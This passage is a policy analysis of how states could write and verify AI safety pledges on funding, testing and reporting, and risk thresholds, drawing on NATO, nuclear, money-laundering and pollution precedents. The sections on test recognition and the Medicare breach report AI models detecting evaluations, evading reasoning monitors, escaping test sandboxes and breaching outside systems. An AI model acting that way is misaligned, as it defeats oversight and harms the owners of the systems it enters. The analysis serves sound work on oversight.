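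The number had a clear meaning because NATO had a common definition of defence spending. The alliance counts payments made during the year, not the amounts budgeted, and includes military pensions. It counts paramilitary police only to the extent that they have military training and equipment and could deploy as soldiers. NATO publishes a figure for every member on this basis, which may differ from the one the member's government uses at home.

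Even so, the definition left governments some choice about what to count. In 2015 Britain began counting items it had previously left out, including war pensions. NATO's rules allowed the change, but the House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in 2016 that Britain would have missed the 2% target without it.

At The Hague in June 2025, NATO allies raised their defence spending target to 5% of national income by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, and up to 1.5% can go to related purposes such as protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, civil preparedness and the defence industry. Members of Italy's government soon suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might qualify. Spending on a centre that looks for cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure could plausibly count towards both NATO's 1.5% and a pledge on AI safety. If states don't want the same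 money to count towards two pledges, the text of the pledge has to rule that out.

The longest argument has been over whether money is the right thing to measure. Greece met the 2% level throughout, but it spent most of its defence budget on personnel and planned its defence with its neighbour and fellow ally Turkey much in mind. Denmark spent a far smaller share of GDP but sent troops into some of the heaviest fighting in Afghanistan. Before the Hague summit, Spain insisted that it could supply all the forces NATO had asked of it for 2.1% of GDP. NATO also has measures of usable forces, and in 2004 it set a goal that 40% of each member's land forces should be deployable. But the results by country have mostly stayed confidential, and public debate settled on the visible spending figure. Something similar could easily happen with AI, where budgets are public and most test results aren't.

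### The United Nations and military budgets

NATO's members are allies and broadly trust one another's accounts, but the United Nations tried to work with the military budgets of rival states. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly endorsed the proposal in December of that year. Western governments objected that nobody could tell what the Soviet budget contained.

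The UN therefore turned to measuring military spending. Groups of experts spent the rest of the decade on a standard form, which 14 states tested before the Assembly adopted it in December 1980. The form asks for spending by type, such as personnel, procurement and research, and by branch of the armed forces. In the 1980s, at most a few dozen states filled it in each year, most of them Western. Participation peaked at about 80 states in 2002, when the UN had 191 members, and states never made the agreed cuts.

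The suspicion was justified. In May 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev disclosed that Soviet defence spending was 77.3 billion roubles a year. The earlier official figure of 20.2 billion had left out most weapons procurement and research.

A government that has promised to fund AI safety gains by exaggerating its spending, whereas one that has agreed to cut its army gains by hiding what it spends. Exaggeration is much easier to check, because other states can refuse to credit any item without a published account behind it and don't have to search for concealed spending. The failure of the UN effort is therefore less discouraging than it first appears. Checking is still difficult for work inside intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, where a state may be doing a good deal for AI safety and be unable to show it.

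### Promises of staff

A government can pledge staff instead of money. Exchange rates and inflation don't affect a headcount, and skilled people are often scarcer than funds. The drafter faces much the same choices as with a pledge of money. The pledge should count only filled posts, since a vacancy adds no testing capacity. It should convert part-timers to full-time equivalents and say whether contractors and staff on loan from companies count. It should also define "technical", or the total may include communications staff. Hiring from another public laboratory raises one headcount by lowering another, so counting those hires as additional staff is double counting.

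Staff counts are a weaker measure now that AI agents do much of the research that people used to do. Two institutes with 100 researchers each may do very different amounts of work if one can run thousands of agents and the other cannot. The model credits for Britain's biosecurity laboratory, for example, could be worth twice the £100 million of public money behind it, and a staff count would not include them.

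A staff pledge therefore also needs a figure for computing time or model use. Money is an awkward unit for this too, because the price of a given amount of AI work keeps falling, so a constant budget can hide a large increase in the work it buys. Headcount is still somewhat informative, because people must decide what the agents should investigate and whether to believe their reports. An institute with plenty of computing power and three employees would be approving work that nobody had read.

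### What the money buys

Input pledges are fairly easy to verify when a state publishes audited accounts and the pledge fixes its baseline and definitions. Without those, even a well-documented budget like Britain's leaves a highest estimate four times the lowest. Comparing pledges between countries depends on the same conditions, because two sums of money can look comparable even when one country counts hospital firewalls and the other doesn't.

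Input pledges are the least closely tied to risk reduction. Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre will depend on execution as well as technology. Stan reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that AI tools had found 500 new flaws in public bodies' systems. The new money speeds up finding flaws, but IT departments with other work to do must then fix them, and attackers can still exploit the flaws until they are repaired.

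The best defence of input pledges is that nothing else can replace the capacity they build. A state cannot keep a promise to test every frontier model if it has no testers, or enforce a limit on risk that nobody can measure. Capacity also takes years to build, so a government that waits for a serious incident will not have a team of experts, a secure laboratory and a working relationship with developers in time to respond. A state with its own specialists can also check a company's claims about what a model can do.

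This argument supports spending on particular things, such as people, laboratories and computing power that the state controls, more than it supports large totals. It is also limited, because Britain's institute would need developers' consent to test their models even with ten times the money.

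## Writing and checking a pledge of testing and reporting

Governments that pledge more than money and staff for a safety institute mostly promise testing or reporting. Many of these process pledges are about as specific as "models will be tested before release". That wording does not specify who is responsible for the testing, and a developer could satisfy it by asking a model ten questions on launch day.

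### What the pledge has to settle

Regulators of pipelines and oil rigs faced this drafting problem long before AI. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, an American expert report, lists the choices a regulator faces when it orders companies to manage their own risks. They include how detailed the requirements should be, whether companies submit their plans in advance or keep them on file for inspectors, what happens when a plan is poor, and whether outsiders must audit the plans. The drafter of an AI testing pledge has seven points to settle.

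| Point to settle | What can happen if the text leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Who must act | The institute and the developer each assume the other did the test |
| Which models | The institute tests a minor model and never sees the flagship |
| At what moment | The test ends the night before release, too late to fix anything |
| By what method | Testers run an automated quiz that the model has seen in training |
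| With what access | Testers use the public website, with every safeguard switched on |
| What the institute publishes | A one-line notice confirms that testing took place |
| What follows a bad result | The developer releases the model anyway |

Companies have left some of these points open in their own policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described some form of oversight, and nine covered when to test. Only seven addressed elicitation, a serious effort to draw out everything a model can do. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. These counts are generous because they include policies that merely state an intention on a subject. The September Call asks for "sufficient access" for evaluators but does not define "sufficient".

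### Rewriting the vague promise

A drafter can repair "models will be tested before release" by taking the seven points in turn.

Writing the pledge starts with identifying who holds the duty. The version below is for a state with power over its own market. Such a state can promise a law that bars the release of a model until the state's institute has tested it.

The pledge also needs to define "models". A list of named products would be out of date within months, and the meaning of "frontier" changes every year. A threshold for the computing power used in training gives a clear line, provided the institute can add models that fall below it. The text also has to cover updates, or a developer could have a weak version tested and then improve it without another test.

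A pledge to test models "before release" needs to specify how many days before, because testers who find a weakness on the last afternoon will be under great pressure to let it pass. It also needs to define release, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and an AI agent with access to the company's systems can do damage during that time.

The test method is the hardest part to write, and experienced regulators have disagreed about how much detail to prescribe. The American pipeline regulator at first let operators customise their safety programmes, then added more detailed requirements because the rules were ambiguous and some operators' safety records caused concern. According to the National Academies, the British and Norwegian offshore regulators kept detail to a minimum because they feared that too much direction would weaken companies' own commitment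 to safety. In AI, any test written into a pledge would soon be obsolete. The pledge should therefore specify who writes the test protocol and how often they revise it, and set only a minimum amount of work.

Testers need access to the version that the developer intends to release, both with and without its safeguards. Otherwise they can't tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that its safeguards block. Some details of the results should be withheld because they could help an attacker, but the dates and subjects of tests, and any refusals of access, can be published without harm. The pledge also needs a clause that sets out what action bad results trigger, because otherwise no one is obliged to act on them.

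Here is a version that settles all seven points, with invented numbers:

> From 1 January 2028, the law will bar any developer from releasing a covered model in the country, or putting it into general use among staff there, until the national institute has tested it. A covered model is any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, any later version of such a model, and any other model that the institute names in writing. At least 45 days before either step, the developer will give the institute the version it intends to release, with and without safeguards. Five specialists will test it for at least 20 working days, following a protocol that the institute revises every six months. If they get usable help from the model with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, the developer may not release it until the institute has confirmed a fix. Within 30 days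 of each decision, the institute will publish the dates of the test, the subjects covered, any refusal of access and the result.

Testing one model under the clause would take five people 20 days, or 100 working days. If all 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025 had required such a test, the institute would have needed 9,500 working days, or about 43 people working 220 days a year. Britain's institute, with over 100 technical staff, could in theory do this, but its staff have other work, and the words "any later version" could multiply the number of tests several times.

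Offshore regulators are also limited by how many experts they have. Britain and Norway review safety plans before work begins and keep a large expert staff to do so, while the American pipeline regulator reviews plans afterwards and needs fewer specialists. A country with ten testers would do better to test a few models well than to test many badly.

### Three levels of checking

Someone checking this pledge can ask whether the rule exists, whether the institute carried out the procedure, and whether the procedure was good enough to find the problem. A yes to one question is weak evidence of a yes to the next.

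A foreign official can confirm that the rule exists just by reading the law. Checking whether the institute carried out the tests takes more work, but the official can compare the institute's notices with the dates on which developers released their models. Judging whether the tests were good enough is much harder, because when a test finds nothing, the testers may have missed something or there may have been nothing to find.

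One way around this is to give testers a model with a flaw that someone else already knows about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective within three days. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that a test's success can depend on how much access the testers have.

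### Peer review of nuclear safety

States already have a process pledge of this kind in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996. Members report on how they keep their nuclear power plants safe, put written questions to one another, and discuss the answers in Vienna. They repeat this cycle every three years, according to the French nuclear regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

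The rule applies to all 98 members, but not all of them follow the procedure. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records their compliance in unusual detail and by name. For the April 2026 meeting, 13 members filed no report and 11 filed late, so about three-quarters reported on time. Eleven did not attend the meeting, and another eight attended but did not give their presentations. Thirty-three members asked no written questions. The others sent 5,481 and received answers to all but 79.

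None of the 13 members that filed no report has a nuclear power plant, so their absence is less serious than it may look. But China, which is building more reactors than any other country, filed late, and Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, was one of three members that did not answer the questions put to them.

The review itself is gentle. Members meet in seven groups, and each group agrees its report on a country by consensus, so a state can hold out against criticism it dislikes. In 2026 the groups recorded 229 good practices and areas of good performance, and 221 challenges and suggestions. They also applied different standards, despite checklists meant to prevent this. *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a notice from the Lithuanian regulator VATESI, reports that all participants agreed the country was properly fulfilling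 its obligations. That may well be true, but agreement reached this way is not strong evidence for it.

Japan had been through four of these reviews before March 2011, when a tsunami far higher than the Fukushima Daiichi plant's defences led to meltdowns in three reactors. Japan had kept its promise to report, and other governments had kept theirs to read and ask questions, but the reviews did not get the plant the sea wall or protected backup power it needed.

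States at the 2026 meeting disagreed about which state should report on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia occupies. Russia tried to report on it, but the UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) rejected the attempt and argued that only Ukraine was entitled to do so. A milder version of this dispute could arise over AI if a company trained a model in one country and ran it from another, so a reporting pledge should settle in advance which state reports.

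### Laws and results against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has scored countries' laws and results separately since 2013. Its technical compliance ratings cover whether a country's laws and institutions meet each of 40 recommendations. Its effectiveness ratings cover how well the country's system achieves 11 outcomes, such as investigating laundering and confiscating criminals' money. Assessors from other countries read the laws and then spend about two weeks on site, asking for cases and statistics.

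The two sets of marks differ widely, so checking only the laws would have given a far too optimistic picture. In April 2022 the Task Force reported that countries had satisfactorily implemented 76% of its recommendations on paper, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed scored only low or moderate on preventing money laundering through banks and other businesses. On the true ownership of companies, 52% had adequate laws, but only 9% were achieving adequate results.

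Low marks for effectiveness alone can start the process that puts a country on the Task Force's "grey list" of states under increased monitoring. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income, so governments have a strong reason to care about their marks.

Even so, the effectiveness marks do not measure how much money criminals launder, since nobody knows the total. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, argued in 2018 that many of the "outcomes" are activities and outputs, such as investigations opened and assets seized. A score for AI testing would have the same weakness, because an institute could earn a high mark for finding many flaws even if many dangerous ones remained.

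### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Countries seldom find out how good their disaster preparations were, but COVID-19 tested nearly all of them at once. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index had scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics, using 140 questions on topics such as laboratories, surveillance and emergency plans. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second with 77.9. By May 2022 the United States had recorded a million COVID-19 deaths, more than any other country.

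Researchers have argued ever since about what this proves. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* covered the pandemic in 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted lower infection rates better than the scores did.

Defenders of the index reply that the raw comparison is unfair. Well-prepared countries tend to have older populations, which the virus hit harder, and better laboratories, which detect more of the deaths. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues in *BMJ Global Health* compared countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level, and adjusted for age. On that measure, countries with higher scores did better, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. The index had also ranked the United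 States 175th for access to healthcare, a warning sign that was hidden by its overall rank.

The defenders are probably right that capacity helped on average, and the critics are right that a government can have excellent laboratories and plans and use them badly. Much of the dispute could have been avoided if the index had specified in 2019 which outcome would be a fair test of its scores. Governments that score one another's AI testing could choose their test before the first serious incident, when nobody yet knows which of them it would favour.

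### Whether duties to plan and review work

The best evidence that process duties can improve results comes from pollution regulation. In the early 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but let each factory set its own goals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 factories to compare factories under these laws with factories elsewhere.

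Factories under the laws cut their releases by more than comparable factories did, and they were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash put the difference in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes), a reduction of roughly 30%. The difference was no longer detectable after about six years. A likely reason is that factories find the cheap improvements when they first plan, and later planning turns up little else they would choose to do voluntarily. The effect of an AI pledge that relies on companies' own safety plans may fade in the same way unless someone keeps raising the requirements.

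Other estimates are lower. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a study by Bui and Kapon of nearly 6,500 factories over 16 years, found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut the average factory's releases by 11% to 15%. Both studies use figures that the factories reported themselves. Factories also leave the register when their use of a chemical drops below a threshold, so the recorded fall in releases can be larger than the real one.

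Some schemes achieve little. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal programme that some 300 metal-finishing firms joined. The firms' environmental record improved, but much of the improvement came before the programme began in 1998. In a campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston, setting goals mattered largely because inspections and penalties followed. Participants at the conference where researchers presented these studies warned that, without real incentives, firms may set up a management system and otherwise carry on as before.

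Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this experience to AI. They favour duties to identify and manage risks over fixed technical rules, because AI systems and their uses vary widely and change quickly. They also cite a fall in food-borne illness after food companies had to plan for hazards. They accept that good results are never guaranteed, and they would let regulators see companies' documents and training data and have outsiders audit the companies' plans.

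The evidence applies only partly to AI. Factories release chemicals every year, so researchers can see whether a law made a difference. The National Academies found that when disasters are rare, changes in risk seldom show up in accident records, and they recommended collecting data on near misses. For AI, near misses would include misuse attempts that a safeguard barely stopped and cases where agents entered systems without permission.

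### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one random example of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

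Models have since become more capable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in a November 2026 review, recorded more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test in the invented clause above.

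Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The regulators had followed their procedure faithfully for years, but independent researchers exposed the gap by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas a language model can learn to distinguish a test from real use without anyone intending it.

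A pledge can apply the remedy that worked for cars by requiring developers to monitor a sample of real use after release and compare it with behaviour in the tests. It can also require testers to publish how often a model's output mentioned that it was being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers with access to a model's internals can also study how test awareness affects its behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that misbehaviour rose in some cases. Outside testers could repeat that experiment only if a developer gave them this access.

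A testing pledge should also cover the isolation of the computers on which the tests run. The President of the Republic of Finland published the September Call with a warning that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. That month, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

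### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

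The delay was at least two months. A reporting deadline, which the Manchester Compact lacks, would help, but the drafter also has to say when the reporting period begins. If it begins when a company has confirmed what happened, a slow investigation pushes back the deadline. It is better to begin it when anyone at the company first has good reason to suspect a breach, even though some early reports will turn out to be wrong.

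The definition of an incident matters just as much. A rule that covered only serious harm might have missed this case, because its effects were minor. The drafter can define an incident by what the AI system did, such as entering a computer system without permission, so that the company doesn't have to assess the damage before reporting. The text should also require the company to tell both its own regulator and the government of the country where the breach occurred. Australia signed the September Call, but a government can share with others only what a company has told it.

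Outsiders cannot easily count the incidents a company never reported. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a paper on toxic releases, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A country whose developers report 40 incidents may therefore be safer than one whose developers report four. To find unreported incidents, a regulator needs the right to inspect a sample of agents' activity logs, or a confidential channel for employees. Coglianese and Crum suggest building on aviation's reporting system, which lets witnesses anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots.

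Governments can make these duties binding. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

### How well other states can judge the work

If a process pledge sets dates and requires publication, other states may find it fairly easy to verify that an institute has carried out its tests. To judge whether the tests were any good, they would need access to the same models or an invitation to watch, and they will not often get either.

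Countries can be compared if assessors share a common method and are willing to give bad marks. The anti-money-laundering body has managed this by sending teams to each country and attaching consequences to the results. The nuclear convention has most of the same paperwork but gives no marks, and its review groups still judge by different standards.

How directly testing and reporting reduce risk depends mainly on what happens after a bad result. A test that can stop a release may prevent harm directly. A report that arrives three months late is usually too late to prevent the harm, although it may still help other developers avoid the same failure.

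A government that wanted others to trust its institute's tests could add a yearly check to the clause. An outside body would secretly include a model with a planted flaw among those the institute tests, then publish whether the institute found the flaw.

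## Writing and checking a pledge to keep risk below a level

A government can promise a result, as well as resources and procedures, by pledging to keep the risk from AI below a stated level. Specialists call this level a risk threshold. It combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

### What a risk threshold has to state

A promise of "low risk" means little until the text names a kind of harm, a severity, a probability, a period and a scope. Here is an invented pledge that names all five:

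> In each calendar year from 2028, there will be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that general-purpose AI models released by developers in this country cause, or substantially help someone to cause, an event that kills more than 1,000 people anywhere in the world.

| Element | In the example | If the drafter chooses differently |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Deaths | Economic damage needs a limit of its own |
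| Severity | More than 1,000 deaths in one event | A lower figure brings in smaller and likelier accidents |
| Probability | Below 1 in 10,000 | A loose limit may allow every model, and a strict one may allow none |
| Period | One year | The same probability per decade is ten times as strict |
| Scope | All models from one country's developers | A limit on each model lets the total risk grow with the number of models |

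Regulators already use probabilities of this order. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The scope of the limit is easy to get wrong. Suppose the limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to each model separately, and all 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025 were at the limit. If the risks were independent, the chance of a disaster would be nearly 1% a year and about 9% over ten years. The United States, with 50 of those models, would be allowed 50 times as much risk as Britain, with one. A limit on each country's total risk avoids both problems, but each government then has to divide that total among its developers.

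### From Seoul to the Manchester Compact

Risk thresholds entered AI diplomacy at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), quotes the signatories as recognising their role in identifying the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate safeguards. The signatories hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

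The sixteen companies at the same summit went further than the governments. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to stay within their own thresholds of intolerable risk when developing a model as well as when releasing it. They could define the thresholds by estimated risk, model capabilities, or other factors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies with thresholds had defined them by capability and did not seem to use limits on the likelihood and severity of harm.

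The companies also agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments had joined. Governments have so far agreed on little that companies could align with. CFG urged them to adopt interim thresholds in Paris, but the summit's declaration contained none, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. The September Call of 2026 and the Manchester Compact didn't set any thresholds either.

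Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had no domestic threshold either. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The first was that the framework did not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Two and a half years after Seoul, no public agreement between states is known to specify a maximum acceptable level of risk from AI.

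### The survey of experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of what specialists think about thresholds. It is a white paper by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, who invited 379 people to take part in autumn 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts. Of these, 166 took part, and nearly half of those who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. Respondents rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

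| Statement, shortened | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes thresholds hard to set and check | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a system | 1.22 |
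| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically bar release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents most wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, but they also agreed that the methods for estimating risk are unreliable. This is probably why their average answer on an automatic bar was neutral, since few people would want a strict rule that depends on a number they distrust. They were much keener on the softer response of examining a system further before releasing it (1.49).

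They favoured separate limits for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage. They also supported a second, lower level, below which a risk needs no further attention. Between the two levels, a company would have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British safety law has long used this principle for factories and oil rigs.

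Respondents did not settle on one way to choose the figure. They mildly supported expert opinion, the limits used in other industries and cost-benefit analysis, with an average score of about 0.6 for each. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Respondents preferred that panels of governments, companies, academics and affected people set the levels. The parliamentary committee instead held that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. A panel can estimate the risk, but only an elected government has much claim to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

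The survey is two years old and had no question on whether thresholds suit AI at all. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that thresholds do.

### Why a clean record proves little

Checking a low risk threshold by experience takes many trials. Suppose a system has the same small probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes every trial is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which there would be no failures in n trials only 5% of the time. At that value, np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

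To show that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 per system-year (one AI system in use for one year), a checker needs about 30,000 system-years without a failure. If 95 models were in use at any time, collecting that many system-years would take about 316 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 system-years.

Counting every copy of a model as a separate system doesn't solve this, because the copies all have the same flaws. A trick that works on one will usually work on the rest, so the trials are not independent.

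The failure rate would also have to stay constant while the record builds up. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, which means the length would grow more than fivefold in a year. A clean record from last year is therefore weak evidence of how often today's more capable systems will fail.

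Testing is much faster than waiting, because a laboratory can run thousands of trials in a day. An unsigned essay, *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, describes a hypothetical charity whose AI agent passes 10,000 tests without leaking a donor's details. By the 3/n rule, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If it handled a million similar requests a day, that rate would mean 300 leaks a day. The bound holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and an attacker will look for requests that nobody tested.

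A limit on common failures is much easier to check. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes only 300 trials without a failure, so a government could reasonably promise such a limit and have someone verify it. A pledge to limit rare disasters has to be based on something other than a track record.

### Reactors, aircraft and AI models

Nuclear regulators also set targets that operating records cannot confirm. A common benchmark is that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, but confirming that target would take 30,000, even if no core had ever been seriously damaged.

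Engineers instead calculate the risk from its parts. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, both backup generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 such outages, and power then stays off long enough to damage the core 1 time in 5. Multiplying these gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for that route to an accident. Engineers do the same for the other routes and add the results, using failure records from large numbers of pumps, valves and generators.

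The result is only as accurate as its assumptions. At Fukushima, the same wave knocked out nearly all the backup generators. A calculation that treated their failures as independent would have put the chance of this close to zero. Five power reactors have had major core meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the benchmark, although several of the reactors were old designs.

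Aviation rules are stricter still. A failure that would destroy an airliner must have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this with one aircraft would take about 340,000 years of faultless flying, so manufacturers also use data on individual components. Software is treated differently. The industry's main software standard assigns no failure probability to code and requires stricter development and checking for more critical programs. In 1993 the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that nobody could feasibly measure the reliability of life-critical software at such levels.

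An AI model is harder to analyse than aircraft software because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. It also lacks parts with known failure rates, such as the pumps and valves in a plant. Its failures can depend on people who study its defences and deliberately try to cause them, unlike storm damage to a plant.

A calculation of the risk from biological weapons would multiply the number of people who might try to build one, the share who would use a model, the chance that the model gives them real help, and the chance that this help makes the difference between failure and success. Testers can measure the chance of real help to some extent. If analysts knew each of the four numbers only to within a factor of ten, the highest estimate of the risk would be 10,000 times the lowest. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of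 advanced AI, and a risk threshold needs such tools more than any other kind of pledge does.

CFG proposes using expert consensus until better data exist, as specialists in radiology and food safety have done. But AI experts disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for forecasters with strong track records. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, saw a more than 10% chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years. The invented pledge would allow about a 0.1% chance of a far smaller disaster over the same period. A panel that shared Hubinger's view could hardly approve any leading model, while other qualified people might approve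 them all.

Pressure can also distort risk estimates. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster. An AI company's managers would have similar reasons for optimism, and outsiders may be unable to correct them. AJ Bell also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's institute.

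### Counting incidents instead

A government could avoid using probabilities by pledging to reduce the number of incidents. At least some of the figures needed for such a pledge exist. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

Such a rise can reflect more attacks, more reporting by victims, or investigators who are quicker to suspect AI. The Prime Minister's Office cited the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as the evidence that AI had enabled it, and said that investigations were still under way. On that evidence, two careful officials could disagree about whether to count the attack as AI-enabled.

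A pledge to reduce the number of reported incidents would penalise honesty, because compulsory reporting tends to raise that number. Britain's reporting rules were still unsettled in autumn 2026. The chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the AI minister, in a letter of 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), what reporting requirements applied to an incident that July. OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

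The count can also be low when the risk of disaster is high, because the catastrophe that the pledge is meant to prevent adds nothing to the count until it happens. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, a drop in embarrassing chatbot errors would be weak evidence that a model could not help someone start an epidemic.

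Incident counts are still useful for finding out what goes wrong. Governments will get more honest counts if they promise to investigate and publish incidents but leave the total out of the pledge.

### Harm that crosses borders

Even when a disaster is well documented, it may be unclear which state broke its pledge. An attacker in one country could use a model built in a second and hosted in a third to disable hospitals in a fourth. The invented pledge makes the developer's country responsible. A pledge about harm to a country's own residents would instead make the fourth country responsible, though it may have had no power over the model.

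Britain has few frontier developers, so it could promise fairly safely that British models will not cause a disaster. A promise that no AI will cause a disaster in Britain would mean more to the public, but keeping it would depend mostly on other governments. The parliamentary committee noted that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are difficult to control after release.

Luck also distorts the record. One state might let a model that gives usable help with a weapon stay on the market for a year in which nobody asks for that help. Another might run an excellent testing programme and still miss the one weakness that an attacker finds. Judging only by results would mean finding that the more careful state broke its pledge while the other kept it. Luck evens out over thousands of events, as it does for car insurers, but waiting for thousands of AI disasters would be unacceptable.

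### The promise that humans will always keep control

The most ambitious commitment in the British proposal is also the hardest to support with evidence. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called on nations to agree that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". Read literally as a risk threshold, this sets the tolerable probability of losing control at zero, for every system and indefinitely. No record can show that this threshold is met, because n trials without a loss of control only put the probability below about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

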